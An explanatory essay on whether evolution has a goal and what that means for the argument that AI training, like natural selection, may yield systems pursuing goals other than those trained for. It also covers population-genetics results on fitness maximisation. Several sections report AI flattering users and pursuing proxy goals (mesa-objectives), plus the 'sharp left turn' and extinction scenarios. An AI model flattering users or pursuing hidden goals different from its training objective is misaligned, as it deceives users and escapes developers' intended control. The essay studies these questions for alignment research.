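# Whether evolution has a goal, and what that implies for comparing it with the training of AI systems

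## Natural selection, gradient descent and the argument that compares them

Natural selection and gradient descent both produce complicated, capable systems through many small changes. Natural selection shaped the bodies and brains of living things. Engineers use gradient descent to train neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. People who worry about advanced AI often compare the two. They argue that evolution optimised humans to pass on their genes, but humans turned out to want other things, so an AI system may also end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for. Critics answer that natural selection has no goal, so humans cannot have departed from it, and that it consists of many local pressures that differ between species and periods. The dispute affects how far developers can rely on training to determine what a powerful AI system will do.

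### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection needs three conditions. The members of a population vary, offspring tend to inherit the variations of their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Biologists often credit a formulation of this kind to Richard Lewontin. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his conditions the bare minimum and counts computer viruses as a marginal case, since the most infectious ones survive but often do not mutate. Where all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes, and that change is natural selection. (Evolution is the wider term. Chance and migration also alter populations, but only selection produces adaptations.)

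Natural selection requires no foresight. Bergstrom and Dugatkin's textbook chapter *Natural Selection* explains that mutations arise at random with respect to what the organism needs. In *The Nature of Natural Selection*, Futuyma (2004) describes natural selection as "nothing more than a statistical difference in reproductive rate". He would also like to abolish the slogan "survival of the fittest", because survival matters only if it leads to reproduction.

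Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a variant or an organism in a given environment. Suppose an island holds 900 birds with thin plumage and 100 with thick, and for simplicity that each chick has a single parent and copies its plumage. In the island's cold winters, a thin-feathered bird leaves on average 2 chicks that live to breed, and a thick-feathered bird leaves 2.2. Those two numbers are the fitnesses of the variants. The next generation contains 1,800 thin-feathered birds and 220 thick-feathered ones, which raises the thick-feathered share from 10 per cent to about 10.9. The ratio of thick to thin grows by a tenth every generation, and after 24 generations thick-feathered birds are the majority. On a warmer island, the thin-feathered birds might have the higher fitness.

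An organism can also spread its genes by helping relatives, who are likely to carry copies of them. Its inclusive fitness is its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. If the birds again have two parents, full siblings have a relatedness of one half. A bird that forgoes one chick of its own to let its sister raise three more changes its inclusive fitness by −1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5, and a heritable tendency to help in such cases will spread. If the sister raises only one extra chick, the change is −0.5 and the tendency will become rarer. This is how sterile worker ants can exist. As Futuyma remarks, a sterile genotype can persist only through kin selection.

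### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large networks have billions of them. Engineers choose the form of the calculation but do not set the parameters by hand. They also choose a loss function, which measures, as a single number, how far the network's outputs are from what is wanted. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this number.

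A network with one parameter, w, can illustrate a step of gradient descent. The network multiplies its input by w, and the engineer wants an output of 6 for an input of 2. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. The loss is commonly the square of the error, here 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from w. The new w is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3, where the loss is zero. In a real network, the same calculation gives a slope for every parameter, and each step changes all of them at once.

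In the first phase of training a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next in the text. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. In both cases the engineer specifies a score, and gradient descent finds parameters that do well on it.

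### The criterion and the inner goal

Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) describes what the two processes have in common. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of thinking.) When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, an inner algorithm picks moves based on what is on the screen, and an outer algorithm, gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. The evolution of the human brain also involved two algorithms, with the brain as the inner one and natural selection as the outer one.

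The outer process has a selection criterion, a rule or condition that determines which variants are kept, whether or not anyone chose it. The inner system may or may not have an inner goal, an aim that it pursues itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a bottle cap. A designer searched for a shape that holds water in, and the cap does this without aiming at anything. On the paper's account, most plants were likewise selected for fitness but do not aim at it. A brain or a program is different if it compares possible plans and picks the one that scores best by some internal standard. The paper calls the outer criterion the base objective and the internal standard the mesa-objective. "Mesa-objective" is narrower than "inner goal", since it covers only systems that run an internal search against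 an explicitly represented objective.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program trained on mazes in which every door is red, with a reward for reaching a door. A program that aims at doors and a program that aims at red things behave identically in these mazes and earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second program will skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door. In their notation, training picks the parameters whose behaviour scores highest on the base objective, and that behaviour is whatever scores highest on the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective therefore affects the training score only through the behaviour it leads to in the situations that training contains.

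### The argument from evolution

The argument applies this distinction to the human case:

1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness.
3. So a system optimised for X need not pursue X.

An AI system trained on some loss or reward is then another system optimised for some X. In the first premise, fitness is a target, but some critics hold that it is only a measure.

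The second premise allows that most people want children, but denies that they want what the criterion counts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend it in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One page, *A lot of people want kids*, points out that sperm banks have to pay their donors. It also imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and leaves the child healthier and otherwise unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually accept the treatment, although it would end the family's genetic line. Another page, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained…*, reports a half-joking poll of Yudkowsky's Twitter followers. It asked whether they would pay one dollar for a million children to be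 born next year, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents declined. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking this too seriously, because his followers are an odd sample and the imagined offer came from "a shady superbeing".

A single case is enough to support a conclusion as weak as "need not". Those who want a stronger conclusion add reasons to expect a mismatch. One reason is that many inner goals fit the same training record. In the supplement's example, an AI trained to paint a barn red might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Hubinger and colleagues add that proxies save computation. If a child cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, an inference it doesn't need if it dislikes pain.

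The first two premises predate their use in AI safety. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky adopted the idea from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that organisms carry out inherited adaptations rather than calculating what would maximise their fitness now. Human taste buds suited a world in which sugar and fat were scarce, and people still have the same taste buds now that ice cream is cheap. The essay is about human beings and does not discuss machines.

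Hubinger and colleagues used the comparison in a 2019 technical account of machine learning, but only in a limited role. In a footnote, they call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and warn that it would not hold up under intense scrutiny. They base their case for expecting mismatched goals on separate arguments about training.

Yudkowsky put far more weight on it in June 2022. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is his numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and evolution appears in several of them. Point 16 repeats the argument above and adds that human evolution is the only observed case of an outer process producing general intelligence. Point 15 concerns timing. Humans departed from fitness late and quickly, when contraception and many other technologies arrived in one burst, rather than when they took up farming. Yudkowsky expects AI developers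 to meet many failures at once in the same way. Soon afterwards, in *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares made the comparison his "central analogy" for what he named the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI system's abilities begin to work far outside its training but its good behaviour does not. Apes could not reason about fitness, so they could not eat for its sake and ate because they were hungry. Humans still eat because they are hungry, although they can reason about fitness.

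The most widely read version of the argument is chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For". In the chapter's supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* applies it to existing chatbots. Training often rewarded them for flattering users, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare the resulting habit to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts, a drive that worked in training but involves no understanding of why it was useful. They conclude that a superintelligent AI would pursue something strange and cause human extinction as a side effect.

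Between 2019 and 2025, writers used the same three lines to support conclusions ranging from "this can happen" to "expect this, and expect it to be fatal". Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is about the gap between those conclusions. Its pessimist, Doomimir, says he has refuted the idea that a system trained on a reward will come to pursue that reward. Its optimist, Simplicia, immediately agrees that the idea is dumb. They disagree about whether someone who studies a training set-up closely can predict what it will produce and choose the set-up accordingly.

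### Three meanings of "general abstraction"

Much of the dispute is about whether selection or training produces general abstractions or only special-purpose tricks. A general abstraction captures what many situations share, so it works in new ones. The term can refer to a goal, a concept or internal structure, and people easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

A general goal is a single aim that a system pursues across situations, such as leaving as many descendants as possible. A liking for sweet things, by contrast, is a specific drive. A general concept is a representation that applies to unfamiliar cases, whether or not the system pursues what the concept represents. Nutrition and inclusive fitness are examples. General structure, or general competence, is machinery that solves many problems, including ones that did not occur while it was taking shape. The ability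 to plan is an example.

A process might produce a concept of a goal, a general competence at achieving it, or the aim of pursuing it, without producing the other two. Biologists have had the concept of inclusive fitness since the 1960s, but they generally do not try to maximise their own. The human immune system can make antibodies against viruses that no ancestor encountered, though it has no concept of disease and no aim. A medieval physician could want every patient to be healthy and still treat them with bloodletting, which usually did not help. The separation is probably not complete, since it is hard to see how a system could pursue something in every situation without at least a rough representation of it.

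The 2022 versions of the argument depend on general competence arising without the matching general goal. Yudkowsky argues in point 22 that a relatively simple core explains why intelligence works across so many domains, but that no comparable core exists for wanting what the outer process selected for. Soares argues that many different kinds of training push a system towards the same effective ways of thinking, while what the system uses them for remains a "free parameter". A finding that selection built humans out of many specific drives would therefore bear on the claim about goals but not the one about competence.

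## The senses in which natural selection has no goal

Biology teachers often say that evolution has no goal. Whether they are right depends on what "goal" means, and people use the word for at least four things. One is a represented aim, such as a chess player's idea of winning, which helps to produce her moves. Another is an endpoint that a process returns to when disturbed, as sweating or shivering brings body temperature back to about 37°C. A third is a quantity that reliably rises, as entropy does in a sealed box of mixing gases. The fourth is a criterion that someone chose, such as the breed standard at a dog show, which the dogs don't know about.

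Nothing in natural selection represents a goal, and nobody chose the criterion by which it selects. It has endpoints only in a weak and local sense. Whether it reliably raises some quantity, such as a population's average fitness, is a separate mathematical question.

### Teleology and teleonomy

Teleology, here the view that evolution itself aims at something, persisted for several decades after Darwin published his theory in 1859. According to the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, in *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), perhaps the most popular rival to Darwin's theory was orthogenesis, which held that an inner drive pushes each lineage in a set direction. Biologists had abandoned it by the 1940s. The fossil record did not contain the perfect series that orthogenesis required, and no known genetic mechanism could have produced them.

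After rejecting teleology, biologists still had to describe organisms that seem to pursue ends, such as a salmon that swims back to the stream where it hatched. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested the word "teleonomic" for systems of this kind. In a passage that Hennig quotes, Pittendrigh wrote that the word would let biologists describe end-directedness without "a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle". They could say that the salmon swims toward an end, reaching the stream, without implying that this later event causes the swimming.

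Mayr narrowed the term "teleonomic" to processes that owe their goal-directedness to a program, meaning coded information that exists before the process starts. Experience can complete the program. A gosling, for example, inherits a readiness to follow a parent and learns after hatching which object to follow. A falling stone and a cooling piece of iron reach an endpoint through physical law, without a program, so they have no goal.

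In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha accepts the contrast between evolution and organisms but doubts the account of programs, because genes respond to their surroundings too much to work as a fixed set of instructions. He finds it more promising to say that a goal-directed system has an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce its behaviour. In some animals, the system compares the represented state with the actual one and acts to change the actual one. The representation need not be conscious. Okasha is unsure whether this covers every case, such as a tadpole's development into a frog. If it doesn't, "goal-directed" may group together processes that have little in common except that they remind people of their own purposes. For example, hunting *Portia* spiders take long detours around obstacles and appear to plan the route in advance, but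 experiments found that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

On either account, natural selection has no represented aim. No part of the process contains a picture of a better organism to compare with the present ones. Some bacteria seem to anticipate changes in their surroundings, but that ability belongs to the bacteria and came from past selection. Mayr remarks that Darwinian evolution in effect starts anew in every generation. He also explains that when a biologist writes that two species evolved barriers to interbreeding "in order to" protect their genetic integrity, this means only that individuals that avoided hybridising left more offspring than those that did not.

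An organism's own goal can also differ from the benefit that made selection favour its behaviour. Freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water each day, are a small and uncontroversial example. The philosopher Larry Wright suggested in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, since experimenters can steer the plankton with lamps. But selection favoured the movement because of a benefit correlated with light. Wright thought this benefit was a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be safety from predators.

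Biologists still talk as if organisms were trying to maximise their fitness, often with good results. According to Wilson's review, Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent, which is often justified, and treating selection itself as an agent, which often causes confusion. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit 2021) describes the popular version of the second habit, in which "mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst.

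Even the first habit has limits, because it assumes that an organism's traits all serve one end. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys sperm bearing a Y chromosome, so they produce far fewer working sperm. Okasha points out that the trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, and that a biologist who asks what the fly gains from it will not understand it.

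Some biologists want evolutionary theory to give the purposes of organisms a larger role. Corning (2026), in *Teleonomy and synergy*, calls Darwin's theory seriously deficient because it left out how living things' own initiatives influence the course of evolution. This influence is real. If a flock of finches starts feeding on cactus, beaks suited to cactus become an advantage, and the population may change as a result. The finches wanted food, though, not better beaks for their descendants. Their goals are among the causes of evolution, but that does not give evolution a goal of its own.

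### How a variant spreads without an aim

A small calculation shows how little selection needs. Suppose a heritable type makes up 1 in 1,000 of a large population, and its members leave 1 per cent more offspring than the others. There is 1 member of the type for every 999 others, and the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation. The type reaches half the population when the ratio is 1 to 1, so the number of generations, n, satisfies

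1.01ⁿ = 999, which gives n = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694.

For a species with a generation of 25 years, that is about 17,000 years. For bacteria that divide every half hour, it is about two weeks. The same formula gives the rest of the type's history:

| Generation | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 232 | 1% |
| 473 | 10% |
| 694 | 50% |
| 915 | 90% |
| 1,156 | 99% |

Each step depends only on the current ratio and the factor of 1.01, not on later generations or the type's eventual success. The curve can still look like a pursuit to someone who sees only the whole of it, because it rises slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off near 100 per cent.

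Chance and environmental change make the lack of an aim easier to see. The calculation leaves out chance. By an approximation due to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, a single new mutant with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting line, so most such mutations are lost even though they are useful. Selection also does nothing to protect earlier gains when the environment changes. After 500 generations the type has reached nearly 13 per cent. If conditions then change so that its rivals have the 1 per cent advantage, the type will be back at 1 in 1,000 after another 500 generations.

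### Endpoints without goals

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone. He looked for persistence, meaning that a system makes up for disturbances, and plasticity, meaning that it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. His example was the way the human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent.

Selection in a constant environment meets these standards rather well. If a storm kills half the members of the favoured type while they are still rare, their share starts climbing again and reaches half the population about 70 generations late. If the type starts at 1 in 100,000, it still reaches half, after about 1,157 generations. But a marble in a bowl meets the standards equally well, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back after a push. Nagel did not want to credit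 the marble with a goal, so he added a condition to exclude it. Okasha judges that no version of this approach has worked. Behaviour alone does not settle which endpoint is the goal, and it cannot explain how a salmon can be heading for a stream that has dried up. Anyone willing to say that the marble has a goal can say the same of selection, but that is a modest claim.

The endpoints also depend on the environment. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps the gene at an intermediate frequency and tends to restore that frequency after a chance fluctuation. Where malaria disappears, selection makes the gene rarer. The gene has a different stable endpoint in each environment, and neither is an endpoint for evolution as a whole. Mayr called natural selection "an optimization process",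 but he denied that it had a definite goal. What selection favours changes so often that lineages follow an irregular zigzag, and many end in extinction.

### Whether the comparison with AI training survives

Some critics think the argument from evolution fails because natural selection has no goal. The argument's first premise is that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness. If selection aims at nothing, people who use contraception have not frustrated any purpose, and their behaviour cannot show how an attempt to instil a goal goes wrong. AI training does have an objective, which engineers write down, so on this view the two cases are not alike in the way the argument requires.

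Defenders of the comparison reply that gradient descent has no goals either and just carries out an update. The arithmetic that adjusted w in the one-parameter network described earlier involves no desire, and neither does multiplying a ratio by 1.01. Gradient descent also resembles the marble. If someone resets w to 5 after training, the next two steps take it to 4.2 and then 3.72, on the way back to 3. If a process must want something to count as an optimiser, then gradient descent doesn't count either, so the objection excludes more than it was meant to.

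The reply is largely right but omits one difference. The computer that trains this network stores the wanted output, 6, compares it with the actual output, 2, and changes the parameter to reduce the gap. This is close to Okasha's account of how an inner representation can produce goal-directed behaviour. Natural selection has no such stored value. A thick-feathered bird leaves more chicks than a thin-feathered one without anything first giving it a score. However, the computer stores only the number the engineer supplied, not her reason for wanting it. In reinforcement learning, it may store only a rule for calculating the reward, with no correct answer.

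A larger difference is that engineers choose a loss function and can replace it, whereas nobody chose fitness. Dog breeders choose which dogs will mate, and peahens' preferences affect which peacocks leave chicks. But heritable traits become common by being passed on to more offspring because of what inheritance and reproduction are, not because breeders or peahens decided that they should.

For the weakest conclusion of the argument from evolution, this difference hardly matters. Imagine that an alien engineer seeded the Earth with the first self-copying molecules about four billion years ago, because she wanted their descendants to leave as many copies as possible, and never interfered again. Every later organism could have lived and died exactly as it did, and people would now want the same things. Contraception might disappoint her, but her wishes would have had no effect on how human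 desires arose. The first premise can therefore do without any suggestion of purpose. It need only say that fitness was the selection criterion in human ancestry. (Whether fitness is unified enough to count as one criterion is a separate dispute.)

The fact that engineers choose the criterion matters more for predicting how AI training will turn out. Engineers who dislike a result can change the loss function or the training data and try again, which nobody did during human evolution. Their involvement also means that training can go wrong in two ways. The loss function may fail to express what the engineers want, and the system's inner goal may fail to match the loss function. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give honest advice but rewards answers that users rate highly, and users give high ratings to flattery. A chatbot that flatters them scores well, and the mistake is in the company's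 choice of reward. Human evolution can illustrate only the second kind of failure, because nobody had an intention that fitness could fail to express. To find that kind of failure in the chatbot, one would have to test whether it still flatters people when flattery lowers the reward.

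## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Natural selection could steadily increase fitness even if evolution has no goal. Ecologists who study animal behaviour often assume that it does. Most population geneticists, who study how the frequencies of genes change, doubt that anyone can justify this as a general rule. The first premise of the argument from evolution, that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness, seems to match the ecologists' view.

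### Four claims about maximisation

"Maximise" can mean several things here. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims. They differ in whether the fitness is a population's average or an individual's own, and in whether they describe where evolution stops or which way it moves:

- **MAX-A** (mean fitness, equilibrium): a population is at a stable genetic equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum, so that any change in gene frequencies would lower it.
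- **MAX-B** (mean fitness, change): if a population is not at equilibrium, selection reliably changes gene frequencies in a way that raises mean fitness, even if other factors keep the population from reaching a maximum.
- **MAX-C** (individual fitness, equilibrium): a population is at a stable genetic equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that maximises its own fitness, or inclusive fitness, among the biologically feasible options.
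- **MAX-D** (individual fitness, change): if a population is not at equilibrium, selection reliably moves it towards a point at which every organism has that best phenotype, even if other factors keep the population from getting there.

An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, including its behaviour. A population is at genetic equilibrium when the frequencies of its alleles, the alternative versions of its genes, have stopped changing.

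MAX-A and MAX-B come from a picture that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. In the textbook version, each point on a landscape is a possible set of gene frequencies, and its height is the mean fitness of a population with those frequencies. Selection pushes the population uphill to a peak, though perhaps not the highest one. MAX-C and MAX-D owe more to economics. Ecologists who treat an animal as if it were maximising its fitness ask which of its options would be the rational choice.

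Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that none of the four claims implies any other. A population's fitness might increase whenever the population changes, yet the population might reach equilibrium before its fitness reaches a maximum, which would make MAX-B true and MAX-A false.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts:

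Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, z̄ is its average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation. An individual's w is its number of offspring, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term, the covariance Cov(w, z), concerns selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term, E(wΔz), concerns inheritance. For each parent, Δz is the average trait value of its offspring minus its own value. E(wΔz) is the average of wΔz over all the parents, so parents with more offspring count for more.

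The equation follows from counting offspring. Each parent has w offspring with an average value of z + Δz, so the average over all offspring is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting z̄ and substituting Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄ gives the equation's two terms. The equation is therefore true of any population, but it can't be used to predict anything without the covariance and the pattern of inheritance.

On the cold island described earlier, 10 per cent of the birds had thick plumage and left 2.2 chicks each, against 2 for the rest. Let z be 1 for a thick-feathered bird and 0 for a thin-feathered one. The average of w, the number of chicks, is 2.02, and the covariance of w and z is 0.1 × 2.2 − 2.02 × 0.1 = 0.018. Dividing by 2.02 gives 0.0089, which is the rise from 10 to about 10.9 per cent. The second term was zero because the chicks inherited their parents' plumage exactly. If one in ten chicks of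 thick-feathered parents instead grows thin feathers, the second term becomes 0.1 × 2.2 × (−0.1)/2.02 = −0.0109. The share of thick-feathered birds then falls to 9.8 per cent, even though they still leave more chicks each than thin-feathered birds do.

The trait can also be fitness itself. The covariance of w with itself is its variance, which measures how much individuals differ in fitness. So if offspring have the same fitness as their parents, mean fitness rises by Var(w)/w̄ each generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives this result in a review of the biological theory. Variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall under this condition. On the island, the rise is 0.0036/2.02, or about 0.0018 chicks per bird.

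This seems to prove MAX-B only under a condition that is hard to meet. Offspring can differ in fitness from their parents because genes mutate, because sex reshuffles them, or because the surroundings have changed. Mutation alone can let a less fertile type win. Suppose one strain of virus makes 2.2 copies of itself, but 15 per cent of them are defective and make no copies, while another makes 2 copies, of which 2 per cent are defective. The first strain produces 1.87 working copies and the second 1.96, so the second takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the winner occupies a broad plateau on Wright's landscape and the loser a tall, narrow peak. According to Harris, experiments with evolving viruses have confirmed the effect.

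### Two readings of Fisher's theorem

R. A. Fisher had stated a similar result in 1930. His fundamental theorem of natural selection equates the rate of increase in a population's fitness with its additive genetic variance in fitness. Additive variance is the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes rather than from particular combinations of them. Wright and many others took the increase to be the total change in mean fitness. On this old reading, the theorem would establish MAX-B but not MAX-A, since a quantity that never falls can stop rising before it reaches a maximum.

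A simple game refutes the old reading. Each member of a population inherits one of two behaviours. Cooperators pay a cost to do something that benefits everyone, while defectors enjoy the benefits and pay nothing. If p is the share of cooperators, let a cooperator's fitness be 1 + 2p and a defector's 2 + 2p. A defector leaves one more offspring than a cooperator whatever p is, so defectors always become more common. Mean fitness is p(1 + 2p) + (1 − p)(2 + 2p), which simplifies to 2 + p. It is 3 when everyone cooperates and 2 when nobody does. If cooperators start at 90 per cent, the population develops as follows:

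| Generation | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.80 | 3.80 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 64% | 2.29 | 3.29 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.35 | 2.35 | 2.18 |
| 15 | 1% | 1.02 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

By generation 15, a defector has fewer offspring than a cooperator had at the start. The game violates MAX-B because selection lowers mean fitness in every generation, even without mutation or chance. It also violates MAX-A because the stable endpoint, a population of defectors, has the lowest possible mean fitness. The two claims about individuals still hold. A lone cooperator among defectors would have a fitness of 1 instead of 2, so defecting is the better behaviour for each individual given what the others do. This makes the endpoint a Nash equilibrium.

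Under frequency-dependent selection, a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Birch reports that mean fitness seldom reaches a maximum at equilibrium under such selection. In some models, the population even settles at a point of minimum fitness and then splits into separate lineages.

In 1972 Price proposed a new reading of Fisher's theorem, which the mathematician Warren Ewens later brought to the attention of other population geneticists. On this reading, the theorem concerns only a partial change: what would happen to mean fitness if gene frequencies changed as they do, but every allele kept its present average effect on fitness. For organisms with two copies of each gene, the theorem is

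2Σ(P′ᵢ − Pᵢ)βᵢ = σ²/W̄

where Pᵢ and P′ᵢ are an allele's frequencies in the present and the next generation, βᵢ is its present average effect, σ² is the additive genetic variance in fitness and W̄ is mean fitness.

The first generation of the game shows the difference between the partial and the total change. The share of cooperators falls from 90 to 86.9 per cent. If the two behaviours kept their fitnesses of 2.8 and 3.8, mean fitness would rise from 2.9 to 2.931, because more individuals would have the fitter behaviour. The rise of 0.031 equals the variance, 0.09, divided by the mean, 2.9, as the theorem requires. But the loss of cooperators also reduces every individual's fitness by 0.062, so mean fitness falls by 0.031.

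Fisher probably had something like the partial change in mind. In 1941 he constructed an example in which mean fitness falls, and according to Frank's *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), he insisted that same year that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. Fisher attributed the rest of the change in mean fitness to "deterioration of the environment", which for him included stronger competitors. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) explains that he expected this deterioration to cancel most of the gains from selection, because no population can grow for ever.

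Biologists accept the mathematics of the new reading but disagree about whether the partial change is the effect of selection. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, believes it is. In his example, selfish individuals have more offspring than selfless ones and average fitness falls, much as in the game. He argues that the theorem still gives the right direction for evolution, towards traits that benefit the individual. He thinks the falling average refutes only the old idea that adaptation works for the good of the species.

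Birch and Ewens object that selection also changes the average effects of alleles. In the game, conditions worsened only because defectors spread. Okasha suggests that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, provided that an allele's environment includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that where fitness depends on frequencies, selection cannot act without changing that environment, so Okasha's condition only restates the cases in which MAX-B was already true. Frank expects no resolution, because people who want to isolate one force from a complicated system will always disagree with people who find this misleading. Both sides agree that the cooperators disappear and that mean fitness drops to 2. Therefore, even if Gardner is right about what selection contributes, the theorem cannot be used to predict that a population will become fitter.

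### A population at its peak without the best genotype

The sickle-cell gene produces the opposite pattern. It protects people with one copy against malaria but causes disease in people with two. Suppose that, in a region with malaria, fitness is 0.85 for people with two ordinary copies, 1 for people with one sickle copy, and 0 for people with two sickle copies because the disease kills them before they have children.

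Let q be the frequency of the sickle allele. If people mate at random, a sickle copy is paired with an ordinary copy with probability 1 − q and with another sickle copy with probability q. A sickle copy's average fitness is therefore 1 × (1 − q) + 0 × q = 1 − q, and an ordinary copy's is 0.85(1 − q) + q. The two are equal when q = 0.15/1.15, or about 13 per cent. Below that frequency the sickle allele spreads because its copies are rarely paired with each other, and above it the deaths of people with two copies make the allele rarer.

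At an allele frequency of 13 per cent, mean fitness is about 0.87, the highest that any frequency can give, compared with 0.85 without the allele. Yet only 23 per cent of newborns have the best genotype. About 76 per cent have no protection against malaria, and nearly 2 per cent have the disease.

MAX-A and MAX-B both hold in this model. MAX-C fails because more than three-quarters of the population lack the best genotype at the stable equilibrium. MAX-D also fails. If the sickle allele starts at a frequency of one half, half of newborns have the best genotype. Selection then reduces that share to 23 per cent while mean fitness rises from 0.71 to 0.87. People with the best genotype carry one sickle copy, and when two of them have children, on average only half of the children inherit that genotype.

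### Moran's two-locus result

The sickle-cell model involves a single locus, or place on a chromosome. In one-locus models, mean fitness reliably rises if mating is random, genotypes differ only in survival, and their fitnesses do not depend on gene frequencies. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran showed that this rule can fail when fitness depends on two loci, even if every genotype has a fixed fitness. According to Deakin's summary in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (1973), Moran proved that mean fitness is not a function of allele frequencies alone, that equilibria do not in general coincide with peaks or other level points of mean fitness, and that mean fitness may fall from one generation to the next.

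An invented example illustrates the first of these results. Suppose each organism has one copy of each of two genes. Allele A works well with B, and a works well with b, so organisms with AB or ab have a fitness of 1. The mixed pairs, Ab and aB, give a fitness of 0.5. If half the population is AB and half is ab, mean fitness is 1. After one round of random mating that reshuffles the two genes freely, a quarter of the offspring have a mixed pair and mean fitness is 0.875, although all four alleles still have a frequency of one half. Wright's landscape assigns a single mean fitness to each set of gene frequencies, so this population has no such landscape.

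In this example, the reshuffling of alleles lowers mean fitness, and Fisher would not have counted reshuffling as selection. But sexual populations undergo selection and reshuffling at the same time, and Moran's result concerns their combined effect. An allele can spread because its current carriers do well, then end up in worse combinations in their offspring.

Such failures are less likely under some conditions. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) reports that mean fitness rises in the two-locus model if there is no epistasis, meaning that the effect of an allele at one locus does not depend on the other locus. *Evolutionary dynamics in the two-locus two-allele model with weak selection* finds the same in the limit where selection is weak compared with reshuffling. According to *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011), even then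 mean fitness can behave differently at first, until associations between alleles, like that of A with B in the example, have settled. MAX-B is thus a fair approximation for many traits under weak selection, if their fitness does not depend on what others in the population do.

### Streetcars and formal Darwinism

The ecologists' practice depends mainly on MAX-C, since they want to predict what individual animals will do. The biologist Peter Hammerstein defends a version of MAX-C that applies only in the long run. In his streetcar theory, an evolving population makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before it reaches a final stop. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop. A mutation might one day produce an allele that protects against malaria and never causes sickle-cell disease. If everyone who carried this allele had a fitness of 1, its frequency would at first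 grow by about 15 per cent per generation, because the population's mean fitness is 0.87.

Hammerstein argues that the final stop, where no feasible mutant can invade, is a Nash equilibrium, in which each organism has the best phenotype available given what the others do. This supports a long-run version of MAX-C but not MAX-A, since a population of defectors can be a final stop.

The theory also does not show that populations reach their final stops. Birch points out that this depends on whether the right mutations arise and whether selection favours the same traits for long enough. The biologists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman expect populations in newly colonised habitats, for example, to be near a short-term equilibrium instead. If malaria disappeared before the harmless protective allele arose, the sickle-cell population would never reach its final stop.

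In his Formal Darwinism project, Alan Grafen looks for links between selection and optimal behaviour that do not depend on mutation. He starts from the Price equation without its inheritance term and adds an optimisation programme, a tool economists use to describe rational choice. The programme consists of a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise, which was at first an organism's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

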